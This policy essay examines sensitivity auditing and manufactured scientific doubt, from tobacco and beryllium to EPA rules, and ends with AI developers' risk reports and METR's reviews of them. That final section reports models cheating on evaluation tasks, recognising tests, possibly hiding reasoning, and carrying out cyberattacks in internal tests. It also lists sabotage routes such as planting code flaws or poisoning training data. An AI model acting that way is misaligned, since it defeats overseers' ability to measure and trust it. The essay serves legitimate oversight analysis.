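The rules contain no pass mark. An auditor can report that a model is too complicated, that some assumptions are weak and that the framing is narrow, and the reader still won't know whether to use the model. Defenders can say that a pass mark would make no sense, because a model good enough for choosing a bus route may be unfit for approving a nuclear plant. That is a fair answer for researchers, but a regulator has to make a decision, so it would need to set its own standard for each use.

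Rule 6, "do the right sums", can let auditors bring in their own politics. The PISA auditors object that the test treats education as a means to economic growth, at the expense of personal development and emancipation. Many people would agree, but a parent worried about their child finding a job might think the OECD has its priorities right, and nothing in the audit shows that the parent is mistaken. Similarly, the auditors of the 2050 food plan say that it reflects the viewpoint of rich countries and neglects their power over the food trade. That may well be true, but it's a different kind of criticism from pointing out that a number has too many digits.

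Auditors reply that the politics is already there. Somebody decided that PISA should test certain subjects and not others, and keeping quiet about that decision doesn't make it neutral. Lo Piano and colleagues add that opposing sides can both use the method, one to build a defensible model and the other to attack it, and that each then has to engage with the other's evidence. This is mostly convincing, provided that auditors separate fact from opinion. Anyone can check that the test leaves out art and history, but whether it should give them more weight is a matter of opinion, and an auditor's opinion on that should count for no more than a teacher's. An auditor with legal powers would have to be especially careful to keep the two separate.

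Another objection is that the audit replaces one set of judgements with another, since somebody has to choose the new ranges. Lo Piano and colleagues accept that people can contest those choices too. Each audit could in principle be audited in turn, without end, but the dispute usually makes progress because some ranges are easier to defend than others. For example, the OECD would struggle to defend the assumption that leaving out 7% of pupils adds no uncertainty.

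The broadest criticism is of post-normal science, the outlook behind the method. Lo Piano and colleagues list the "non-separability of facts from values" among its main ingredients, along with the extended peer community. Critics fear that this outlook lowers the standing of expertise. If facts and values can't be separated, someone who dislikes a finding can dismiss it as a reflection of the scientists' values, and a campaigner's hunch may seem to count for as much as years of measurement.

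The footprint dispute supports part of Funtowicz's reply, that specialists have blind spots too, and part of the criticism. People without scientific training can reasonably argue about whether a measure of nature's capacity should go up when farmers use more fertiliser, but the overshoot figure also depends on how much carbon a forest absorbs, which they can't settle by discussion. The strong form of the slogan is therefore wrong, or at least unhelpful, because although a headline number often mixes facts and values, much of an auditor's job is to separate them.

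The published audits can't show whether the fear is justified, because so few of them involved the public. Academics wrote the six audits in the 2022 collection. Lo Piano and colleagues use the separate study of nuclear accident costs as their example of an extended peer community in practice.

### AIDS deaths in Africa

The method's founding paper contains a case that tests both the auditors and their faith in outsiders. Saltelli and colleagues used as an example press claims that United Nations figures for AIDS deaths in Africa were inflated. Journalists are the sort of people an extended peer community is supposed to include, and here they were challenging experts who relied on a computer model.

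They were partly right. In 2004 UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS programme, estimated that 3.1 million people had died of AIDS that year, about three-quarters of them in sub-Saharan Africa. It gave a range of 2.8 to 3.5 million. By 2010, using better surveys, it had cut the figure for 2004 to 2.1 million. The original estimate was nearly 50% too high, and the new one was far outside the original range, an example of the false precision that rule 3 is meant to guard against.

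Even 2.1 million deaths in a year is a catastrophe. In South Africa, the number of deaths registered each year almost doubled between 1997 and 2006, and population growth and better record-keeping explain only part of the rise. Someone who heard only that the figures were inflated could easily have concluded that the epidemic existed mostly in computer models. That would have been a terrible mistake, and a tempting one in the early 2000s, when South Africa's president publicly questioned whether HIV causes AIDS and his government was slow to provide treatment.

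An audit can mislead even when its criticism is correct. Readers learn very little from being told that a number is too high unless they also learn how much too high it is and whether a better number would change what they should do. UNAIDS had published its lower figures by the time the founding paper appeared in 2012, and readers need them to judge the example. The case for providing treatment was just as strong with 2.1 million deaths as with 3.1 million.

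## How demands for certainty and openness have been used to block rules

Journalists who reported that the AIDS figures were too high could mislead readers without meaning to, but companies have caused the same kind of confusion on purpose. When a regulator proposes to restrict a product, its maker can point to real gaps in the evidence, insist that researchers fill them first, and keep selling in the meantime. The most serious objection to a legal duty to audit evidence is that it might give such companies a better way to delay restrictions.

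### Cigarettes, aspirin and beryllium

In the mid-1950s the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton drew up a plan for the American tobacco industry. *Manufacturing Uncertainty* (Michaels and Monforton, 2005) describes its three messages: nobody had established cause and effect, statistics couldn't provide the answers, and scientists needed to do much more research. In 1969 an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote, "Doubt is our product." The companies disputed that smoking caused lung cancer, then heart disease, then illness in non-smokers. They lost the scientific argument each time but held off regulation and compensation for decades. Congress didn't give the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate cigarettes until 2009.

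Tobacco companies could keep selling cigarettes while the safety of smoking was in question, so they only had to prolong the doubt and never had to show that smoking was safe.

Aspirin makers did something similar on a smaller scale. By 1980 four studies had linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome in children with chickenpox or flu. Doctors reported 555 cases that year, and about a third of children with the syndrome died. The industry listed 17 flaws in the studies. With help from the White House budget office, it delayed a public education campaign by two years and compulsory warning labels by four. The labels became compulsory in 1986, and the syndrome has since almost disappeared.

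Some of the 17 flaws may well have been real, and an honest assumption hunt could have produced a similar list. But parents could give a feverish child a different medicine, so even fairly weak evidence justified a label.

In *Doubt is their Product* (Scientific American, 2005), the epidemiologist David Michaels describes the American exposure limit for beryllium, a light metal used in nuclear warheads, electronics and golf clubs. Breathing in tiny amounts can scar the lungs. The limit of 2 micrograms per cubic metre of air dated from 1949. Two scientists had estimated it in a taxi on their way to a meeting. The workplace safety agency, OSHA, adopted this "taxicab standard" in 1971, although the estimate would have received a very low pedigree score.

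Over the following decades, workers fell ill at levels well below the limit. When officials began working to lower it in the 1990s, the leading producer, Brush Wellman, hired consultants from the firm Exponent. Together they wrote papers suggesting that the size, surface area and number of particles might matter more than scientists had thought, and that skin contact might matter too. They concluded that the existing limit might not protect workers, but that changing it would require more research.

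The Department of Energy, where Michaels was in charge of safety, cut its own limit tenfold anyway. OSHA announced in 1998 that it would do the same for private companies, dropped the plan three years later, and in November 2002 asked for more data on particles and skin contact. Most private-sector workers had to wait until January 2017, when OSHA (2017), by then run by Michaels, set a limit of 0.2 micrograms. In announcing the rule, OSHA cited a model standard that industry and labour had developed together. The Labor Department proposed another delay less than two months later, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Obama administration beryllium rule takes effect*, but the rule took effect that May.

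Michaels took part in this fight, so his account of the other side's motives deserves some caution. Manufactured doubt wasn't the only cause of the delay. He writes that new standards take so much time and labour that OSHA had issued them for only two chemicals in ten years, though he thinks the certainty of organised opposition also discouraged officials. He accepts that companies sometimes raise legitimate arguments. The idea about particle size wasn't absurd, which makes this tactic hard to police.

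### The Data Quality Act and the 2006 bulletin

The right to demand corrections from American agencies comes from the Data Quality Act of 2000. Congress passed it without hearings or debate, as two short paragraphs in a 712-page spending bill. Michaels and Monforton cite press reports that a congresswoman inserted it at the request of Jim Tozzi, a former budget office economist who had become an advocate for industry-funded "regulatory reform".

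Groups with oil industry money used the act against a federal report on climate change. Food companies used it against the World Health Organization's advice on sugar, and the Salt Institute used it against official advice to eat less salt. In 2003 a petitioner challenged a 1986 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) booklet on protecting car mechanics from asbestos, complaining that people took it as proof that the EPA had reviewed all the evidence and found brake repair hazardous. The EPA removed the booklet from its website, though no one had shown that the advice was wrong, and more than a year later it hadn't published the revised version it had promised.

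The act was weaker than some of its supporters had hoped. The Salt Institute and the US Chamber of Commerce went to court to establish that companies could sue an agency that rejected their complaints. Environmental Research Foundation (2005) quoted the journalist Chris Mooney's warning that a win could create "a brand-new body of law" made up largely of corporate lawsuits against scientific analyses. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in March 2006, ruling that the act gave nobody a legal right to accurate information.

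In January 2006 the budget office proposed a bulletin setting common standards for agencies' risk assessments, including ranges of plausible estimates. Saltelli and colleagues quote the critic Robert Shull, who saw it as an attempt to "bog the [regulatory] process down, in the name of transparency". The budget office asked the National Research Council to review the bulletin. In January 2007 the Council's committee called it "fundamentally flawed" and recommended withdrawing it. The office dropped it and sent agencies general principles instead.

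Scientists had also pushed the office to soften a proposal a few years earlier. In August 2003 it proposed a peer review system that would have excluded any scientist with a grant from the agency whose work was under review. After dozens of organisations protested, it adopted a milder version.

### The environment agency's transparency rule

In October 2017, Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, revived the idea of disqualifying grant holders. He barred scientists with EPA grants from the agency's advisory committees, saying they had a conflict of interest. Companies don't usually apply for these grants, so the ban mainly affected academics. Between 2017 and 2019, the share of university scientists on the agency's Science Advisory Board fell from 79% to 47%, while the share of industry scientists rose from 6% to 22%. These figures come from the Union of Concerned Scientists, as cited in an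 essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books.

In April 2018 the EPA proposed to make public the data and models behind the key science in its major regulations, in enough detail for outsiders to validate them. This sounds like rule 5 of the audit. But researchers who study the health effects of pollution often can't release their raw data without exposing their patients' identities. Critics said that under the EPA's proposal, the agency could never have justified limiting mercury from power plants.

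The EPA published the final version on 6 January 2021, two weeks before a new president took office. The agency could now use studies with restricted data but would give them less weight, and its administrator, a political appointee, could grant exemptions. Pruitt's successor, Andrew Wheeler, said he wanted the EPA to be able to tell people, "you can check our work".

That's a good aim, but it doesn't require publishing everything. Independent researchers can examine confidential data under a promise of secrecy. The Health Effects Institute did this for two major air pollution studies in 2000 and confirmed their main findings.

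The rule lasted less than a month. On 27 January a federal judge in Montana found that the EPA had wrongly treated it as a procedural rule that could take effect immediately. The new administration then asked him to strike it down, and he did so on 1 February without having to decide whether the EPA had meant it to promote openness or to obstruct regulation.

The essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books calls this strategy "dark transparency". Officials take a principle that no scientist can oppose and turn it into an absolute requirement that much of the evidence fails to meet. They can do this without finding a mistake in the science.

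### The order on "gold standard science"

President Trump signed an executive order with similar aims, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 May 2025. Much of its text could have been written by a sensitivity auditor. Agencies must document uncertainties, "including how uncertainty propagates throughout any models", and mention the important assumptions behind a model's results. They must also release the data and code behind influential findings, with exceptions for national security, personal data and business secrets.

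The order, however, is much less balanced than the audit. It restricts "overly precautionary" assumptions but has no matching clause about overly optimistic ones. It requires agencies to review what they did between 20 January 2021 and 20 January 2025, the dates of President Biden's term. A senior appointee in each agency handles alleged violations and may consult scientific experts when setting up the process, but doesn't have to. The order gives outsiders no right to enforce it in court.

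Marlo Lewis of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomes the order as "a sea-change in national policy". The institute's *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis* also highlights the order's protection for employees with dissenting scientific opinions. FABBS, a federation of behavioural science societies, objects in *Executive Order 'Restoring Gold Standard Science'* (2025) to the order's "sweeping narratives and debatable assumptions", including the claim that public confidence in scientists has fallen significantly in five years. The federation replies that confidence is lower than before the pandemic but has recently risen.

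The order's best example is a climate scenario called RCP 8.5, in which people burn more coal by 2100 than geologists think can be recovered. Agencies had used it to show the effects of higher warming. Anyone who presents it as a likely outcome is exaggerating, and an auditor should object to that.

Agencies soon began reporting what they had done to comply, including the U.S. Department of Transportation (2025) that August. Outsiders can learn more about how officials apply these ideas from the dispute over RCP 8.5. According to SEJ's *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report* (2026), the administration proposed in August 2026 to reframe the worst-case scenarios in the 2023 National Climate Assessment, after UN scientists had called one such scenario implausible. The proposal fits the order's complaint, whether or not officials relied on the order. The president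 had already claimed that experts had admitted they were wrong. Yandell (2026), in *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios*, explains that the scientists' revision was scheduled and partly reflected the world's progress in moving away from fossil fuels.

The climate scientist Andrew Dessler thinks the amendment would basically remove the highest-emission scenarios from the assessment, which he calls a serious mistake in *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table* (2026). Former leaders of the programme that produced the assessment have also defended the rigour of their process in *A response from former USGCRP leaders* (Climate.us, 2026). A sensitivity auditor would want readers to know that RCP 8.5 is very unlikely. Telling them this is different from deleting the severe outcomes, since lower emissions could also cause a lot of warming if the climate is more sensitive than expected.

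The EPA has replaced its independent research office with a unit inside the administrator's own office, according to *EPA's research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says* (Graham, 2026). This change was separate from the order, but it also affects who gets to judge the science.

Procedural rules can also help the other side. Dessler suspects that the administration considered writing a new climate assessment but gave up because the courts would have enforced strict rules on authors and peer review. Those rules come from the milder peer review system that the budget office adopted after the protests of 2003. If he is right, a procedure that critics once saw as favoring industry has protected climate science.

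### Whether rule 3 can restrain bad faith

Under rule 3 of sensitivity auditing, exaggerating uncertainty is as much a fault as hiding it. Saltelli and colleagues give tobacco and beryllium as examples of exaggeration. In Issues in Science and Technology, Saltelli and Funtowicz admit that people could use audits "as a pretext to obstruct the regulatory process", but argue that the best defence is to develop and use models openly from the start rather than protect them from scrutiny.

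This is good advice for a careless regulator, but it doesn't help much against a determined company. The aspirin makers found 17 flaws in four studies that had reached the right conclusion. A motivated expert can find something wrong with almost any study, and answering each point creates the delay the company wants. Saltelli and colleagues are more candid in the 2012 paper, where they concede that correct advice may become "a casualty in the power game".

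Someone also has to apply Rule 3. Each side will accuse the other of distorting the uncertainty, and nobody can be sure of another person's motives. Regulators would do better to ask whether settling the uncertain point would change the decision. Brush Wellman's consultants accepted that the old beryllium limit, which two people had guessed in a taxi, might not protect workers. If particle size had turned out to be crucial, employers might have spent money on a new limit that worked less well than expected. That is a real cost, but a weak reason to keep the old limit.

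A law could therefore require anyone who asks for a delay to explain which finding would make the proposed rule a mistake. It could also set a deadline, after which the regulator decides on the evidence it has. Companies could still act in bad faith, but they would gain much less from stalling.

A procedure with a deadline doesn't work if the people running it act in bad faith, because they can ignore the deadline or write a new procedure. The main protection then is that others can sue, as opponents of the EPA's transparency rule could. The 2025 order gives outsiders no right to sue, though they can still challenge an agency's later decisions under other laws.

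### Who has to prove what

In 1974, OSHA proposed a limit on workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic, after it had caused a rare liver cancer. Manufacturers wanted a looser limit. Hill and Knowlton advised them to say that nobody had shown a health hazard at the levels the manufacturers recommended. In private, the firm reminded its clients that nobody had shown those levels were safe either.

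Both statements were true, so the result depended on who had to prove their case. In most of the older disputes, an agency claimed that a product was harmful and the industry contested it. With AI, the developer usually claims that its system is safe enough and outsiders contest it. Doubt therefore weakens the developer's case, and an audit that uncovers more doubt should help the public.

But that only works if the company loses when the question stays open. In 1973 the makers of dichlorobenzidine, a chemical used in dyes, told OSHA that "not a single case" of cancer was attributable to it. At one factory, workers had switched to it from a known carcinogen in the mid-1960s, too recently for many cancers to have appeared. Researchers later found that people who started work there after the switch had eight times the expected rate of bladder cancer. An auditor could have spotted the timing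 problem in 1973, but unless the law required the makers to prove safety, they could have kept selling the chemical despite the audit.

The table shows what an audit duty does in each situation.

| Who makes the claim? | If undecided, the company may carry on | If undecided, the company must wait or accept limits |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator claims harm | The audit can delay protection, as with beryllium | The audit can correct an unnecessary limit while people stay protected, as when OSHA issues an emergency standard |
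| A developer claims safety | The audit informs the public but stops nothing by itself, as with dichlorobenzidine | The audit protects the public but can delay a useful product, as with a new drug |

An audit duty is therefore safest where the company must wait or accept limits while the evidence is unclear. One reason to put AI developers in that position is that they know far more about their systems than any outsider. A developer that can go ahead whenever the evidence is unclear has a reason to keep it unclear. Vinyl chloride manufacturers, for example, knew that laboratory animals were developing cancer at exposures below the legal limit, and they hid this from regulators.

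The burden of proof also has to stay with the company after release. A drug company must convince the FDA that a new drug is safe enough to sell, but after that the agency often has to show that it is unsafe. In the 1970s, doctors began reporting strokes in young women who had taken phenylpropanolamine, a decongestant and appetite suppressant. The manufacturers eventually agreed to pay for a study by Yale researchers they chose. When those researchers confirmed the danger in 1999, the companies hired consultants to attack their work. In November 2000, the FDA advised companies to stop selling the drug, which it estimated had been causing 200 to 500 strokes a year among adults under 50. The same could happen with AI if a developer had to justify its safety claim only once, before release, and regulators then had to prove that something had changed.

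A serious objection to sensitivity audits is that opponents could use them to keep any AI system off the market indefinitely, because nobody can prove that a system will never cause a disaster. Michaels and Monforton criticise environmental activists who demand certainty that no harm will occur. Michaels gives the example of campaigners who oppose irradiating food to kill microbes, a practice whose benefits he thinks greatly outweigh its risks. A rival company could exploit the same demand for certainty. The law would have to set a level of evidence that an honest developer could reach and give the regulator a deadline.

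### When developers audit the regulator

Even with the burden of proof on developers, regulators would have to make claims of their own. They need thresholds to decide which systems the law covers, and may need forecasts to justify it. For example, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. Nobody can show that danger begins at that number. A company could commission a sensitivity analysis, show that other thresholds are just as defensible, and ask the regulator to suspend the rule until it has a better one. Doubt would then help the company, as in the top left corner of the table.

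American agencies would be especially exposed to such demands. Under the 2025 order, an agency that based an AI rule on an unlikely catastrophe would have to defend using that scenario. The order covers agencies and, where practicable, their contractors, but not a developer's own safety claims. The government could therefore have to document every uncertainty in its case for a rule, while a developer opposing the rule could document none. An agency head can exempt national security work, which may include some AI rules, but that again leaves the choice to a political appointee.

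Regulators should face scrutiny, because a badly chosen threshold can burden harmless companies and miss dangerous ones. But a threshold that only decides who must submit evidence needs much less justification than a ban. If it's slightly too low, some developers will do unnecessary paperwork, and the regulator can raise it later. A company should be free to challenge the threshold but should have to keep submitting evidence while the regulator considers the challenge.

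## What AI developers claim now, and who can check it

Developers have started to write risk reports voluntarily, setting out their safety claims with the evidence and reasoning behind them. Any legal duty to submit evidence would build on these reports. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first in October 2025, and METR has reviewed at least five of the company's safety arguments since then. The reviews are a rare public record of an outsider disputing a developer's claim in detail.

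### From test results to "very low"

Anthropic wrote the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), to practise meeting a requirement in its own safety policy. The report examines whether Claude Opus 4 might act against people's wishes in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe. It considers nine ways this could happen, such as hiding a flaw in code, poisoning the data used to train a later model, or distorting a decision inside a government.

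Bowman and colleagues argued that sabotage by Opus 4 would take skill, a motive and an opportunity, so it would be less likely if any of them were missing. They argued that the model was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide what it was doing on them, and probably had no stable dangerous goals. Their evidence included evaluations, observations of the model in ordinary use, and trials in which auditors had to find a fault that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. They then considered the obstacles to each of nine kinds of sabotage and concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible".

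The claims depend on one another more than the comparison with a thief suggests. If Opus 4 could hide its reasoning, it would be better at sabotage, and tests of its goals would be less reliable because it might be hiding those too. An auditor who tested the effect of weakening one claim alone would underestimate the damage to the overall safety case, just as changing one spreadsheet input at a time misses interactions between inputs.

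Bowman and colleagues called the document a risk report, not a safety case, because they weren't arguing that the risk had fallen below a preset level. That's candid, but it leaves readers to decide whether "very low" is low enough. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also uses the terms loosely, calling the risk "low" in its summary and "very low" in its conclusions. The difference hardly mattered then, but it did by August 2026, when Anthropic changed its verdict from one to the other.

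The August report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Its section on misalignment contains a formal risk model and covers, in order, eight claims, the separate routes to a catastrophe, limitations and an overall verdict. Anthropic discloses some of the weak points. One of the eight claims is that its threat modelling is sufficient, and the limitations include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic also includes Claude's own review of the assessment, though that review is not independent.

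### What METR could see in the pilot

METR read the pilot report without redactions, along with a draft review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team and sample data from earlier tests. Anthropic also answered questions in writing and in calls. In the public version, Anthropic redacted details of how it filters data, trains models and runs its internal research, and how its models differ across generations. METR thought the redactions reasonable and told readers that the only ones that mattered to its assessment concerned the computing power behind Opus 4 and the differences between Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1.

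The most useful part of the review came close to assumption hunting. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its assessment would depend on, such as that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability. The checklist also covered whether training had pressured the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

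This looks like an honest mistake that nobody would have caught without a follow-up question. But the public can read only the checklist, because METR wasn't able to publish Anthropic's answers. METR also wanted to compare those answers with what employees believed, but it had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one interview is weak evidence that there are none.

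METR agreed with the verdict but disputed how firmly the tests could rule out bad goals. A model might learn to recognise a test, or to act on a harmful motive, without putting either into words. METR also couldn't tell how Anthropic had decided that some kinds of sabotage would be too difficult for the model. It wanted the report to identify the critical evidence, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong. Rule 4 requires roughly the same thing.

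An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, largely because Anthropic had dealt with many of the others. But Anthropic had chosen the reviewer, and most of their exchange took place in private.

### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic's next sabotage report, in February 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR again saw an unredacted version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. The company had cut five passages from the public version, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) mostly accepts these cuts, though it says Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not. METR reworded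 one minor point to reveal less about how the company had trained the model.

METR accepted that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but raised two main objections. It thought that Opus 4.6 might have recognised that some of the tests of its goals were artificial. It also knew of misbehaviour that those tests hadn't caught. On METR's own tasks, for instance, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs, compared with five for the previous model, though METR hadn't checked the two models in exactly the same way. If the tests missed some minor misbehaviour, they may also have missed something worse.

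The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model couldn't do. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher within three months, even with better tools. Three had first called this likely and two had said it was already possible, but all five changed their minds after the company followed up with them.

Counting the original answers raises the share from 0% to 31%. The five respondents may have misunderstood the question, but METR suspects the follow-up may have pressured them. Even a true result of 0 out of 16 would be weak evidence about the whole staff, because up to about 17% of employees could still disagree if the 16 were a random sample. Anthropic had published the original answers elsewhere, but anyone who read only the risk report wouldn't have known there was a choice about which answers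 to count.

METR admits that it was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been public for weeks without a major incident. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release wouldn't have that evidence.

Anthropic revised the report in response, and METR then withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions and recommends reading its review of the original. Publishing both reviews is a good practice for an audit law to copy, because otherwise a company could submit a weak argument, let the reviewer improve it, and publish only the result.

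METR was harsher about another of Anthropic's February arguments, that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research and development. Anthropic again relied on a staff survey, and its summary counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it. In May, METR (2026) said it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests. A second version of the review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), takes account of the changes Anthropic planned to make, but still finds that the report doesn't adequately support its conclusion.

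### "Low" risk and a speed-up of 1.97

The incidents that preceded Anthropic's move to "low" were cyberattacks that three of its models carried out during internal tests. The company thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so the choice between the two was a matter of judgement.

Some of the company's earlier reassurance also rested on a safeguard that wasn't fully working. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company retroactively gave a less favourable verdict on one category of chemical and biological risk after finding an eleven-month gap in its filters. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discusses other lapses that the company disclosed, including one occasion when it trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting these problems, but they show why an auditor should check whether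 a safeguard was working, not only whether it exists.

In their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues had less access than METR's earlier reviewers, and they described their work as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the misalignment risk was indeed low, based mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

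A safety argument that rests on a model's limited capabilities gets weaker as models improve. If a regulator accepted "low" on these grounds, it would have to reopen the question with each better model.

METR had much better access for its review of the August report's section on automated research, which it carried out alongside the independent assessment that Anthropic heavily redacted. It saw a private version of the report and extensive internal data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could say when it had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, and also finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

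Anthropic had set this threshold at AI progress twice as fast as before AI began to help. It said in its public report that the speed-up hadn't yet reached a factor of 2, but that it was less confident than before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less reassuring, with a central estimate just below 2 and the comment that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

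An error of less than 2% in that figure would put it over the threshold. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so "not yet" may have been correct. But readers couldn't tell from the public statement how close the call was, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic had told METR about the uncertainty but published a more confident version. An uncertainty analysis is supposed to prevent this kind of misunderstanding.

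METR agreed with Anthropic's verdict on the level of risk in all five reviews, but in at least two it thought the company's argument fell well short of supporting that verdict. Faulty reasoning that reaches the right verdict once may reach a wrong one in a harder case. All five reports would have satisfied a law that required only that an outsider agree with the verdict.

### Whether METR is independent enough

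METR may be too close to Anthropic to judge it fairly. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares an office building with some of them. Financial auditors with similar ties to a client might have to step aside. Gyges also says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

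METR's reviews are much blunter than one would expect from a captured auditor, which weakens the argument about friendships. The argument about authority is stronger. A reviewer with no right to continue its work can be blunt, but the company can then stop inviting it, and the reviewer will know this when it decides how hard to press.

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish its results. This access should make Anthropic's claims far easier for METR to check, if not for other outsiders. The company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and it says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. It has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

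Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that developers' claims are ready for an audit. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she calls the claims "too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. She thinks no company has published a set of claims that covers all the important questions about losing control of AI. She would rather have outsiders investigate those questions and publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the evaluators too.

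This is a good objection to any law that only asks an auditor to certify a developer's claim. It applies less to a sensitivity audit, since an auditor can report that a claim is too vague to test, or that a slightly different assumption would reverse it. But an auditor can't vary an input that nobody has measured. A law would therefore have to make developers produce better evidence as well as give auditors access to the evidence they already have.

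### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

OpenAI mainly publishes system cards, which describe a model's test results and safeguards at release. Its Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and the system card reports whether the model has reached them. Google DeepMind publishes model cards, and for some models a longer report on whether the model has reached the "critical capability levels" in its Frontier Safety Framework.

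Both approaches focus on whether a model has crossed a threshold. This gives critics something more definite to test than the word "low", but it is less informative about how likely a catastrophe is with safeguards in place. People can also dispute where the threshold is, and a test result just below it raises the same problem as Anthropic's 1.97.

Outsiders have also had some access to these companies. OpenAI answered a checklist of assumptions for METR's evaluation of GPT-5, before Anthropic did the same for its pilot. In August 2026, METR published an investigation of an OpenAI incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Cotra says METR described its methods in an appendix but did not include its prompts or code, so other researchers could follow the work but not fully repeat it.

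METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and see unpublished evidence about how the companies control AI agents. METR also wrote each company a private report. The companies could decide which unpublished evidence went into the public report but had no editorial control over that report. This is better than giving them a veto, and the report shows that competitors can submit to the same review. However, all four took part voluntarily, so a company with something to hide could have declined.

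### What the law requires

The European Union imposes the strictest duties. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, must evaluate those models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties began to apply in August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

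A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives most of the detail on how to argue that a risk is acceptable, since the Act says little about it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act.

Signatories must send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the market, with limited exceptions. The report must justify the decision to go ahead and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is the closest any of these laws comes to rule 4. Signatories must also explain their assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other products. They don't have to list every assumption behind their conclusion or rank the assumptions by how much they affect it.

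The code's requirements on uncertainty are fairly demanding. Developers must leave a safety margin for the limits of their tests, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that may work less well than expected. They must explain how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation, and include at least five random samples of what the model received and produced. But they can estimate the risk in words rather than numbers, and nothing requires them to vary their uncertain inputs together. A developer could therefore report a large margin without showing which assumption could eliminate it if wrong.

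A developer must normally have independent outsiders evaluate the model too. It can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searches for qualified evaluators and can't find any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty. After release, the developer must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including its reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards.

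Only the Commission can require the developer to answer. It can demand documents, examine the model and appoint independent experts to help. Companies that build on a model can complain to the AI Office, and an official panel of scientists can alert it to a danger, but members of the public have no right to a reply. They may not even see the developer's argument, because signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they can leave out sensitive information.

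California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and its results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

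The law doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators, list their assumptions or report uncertainty. It does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a developer redacts something for security or to protect trade secrets, it must describe the kind of information removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

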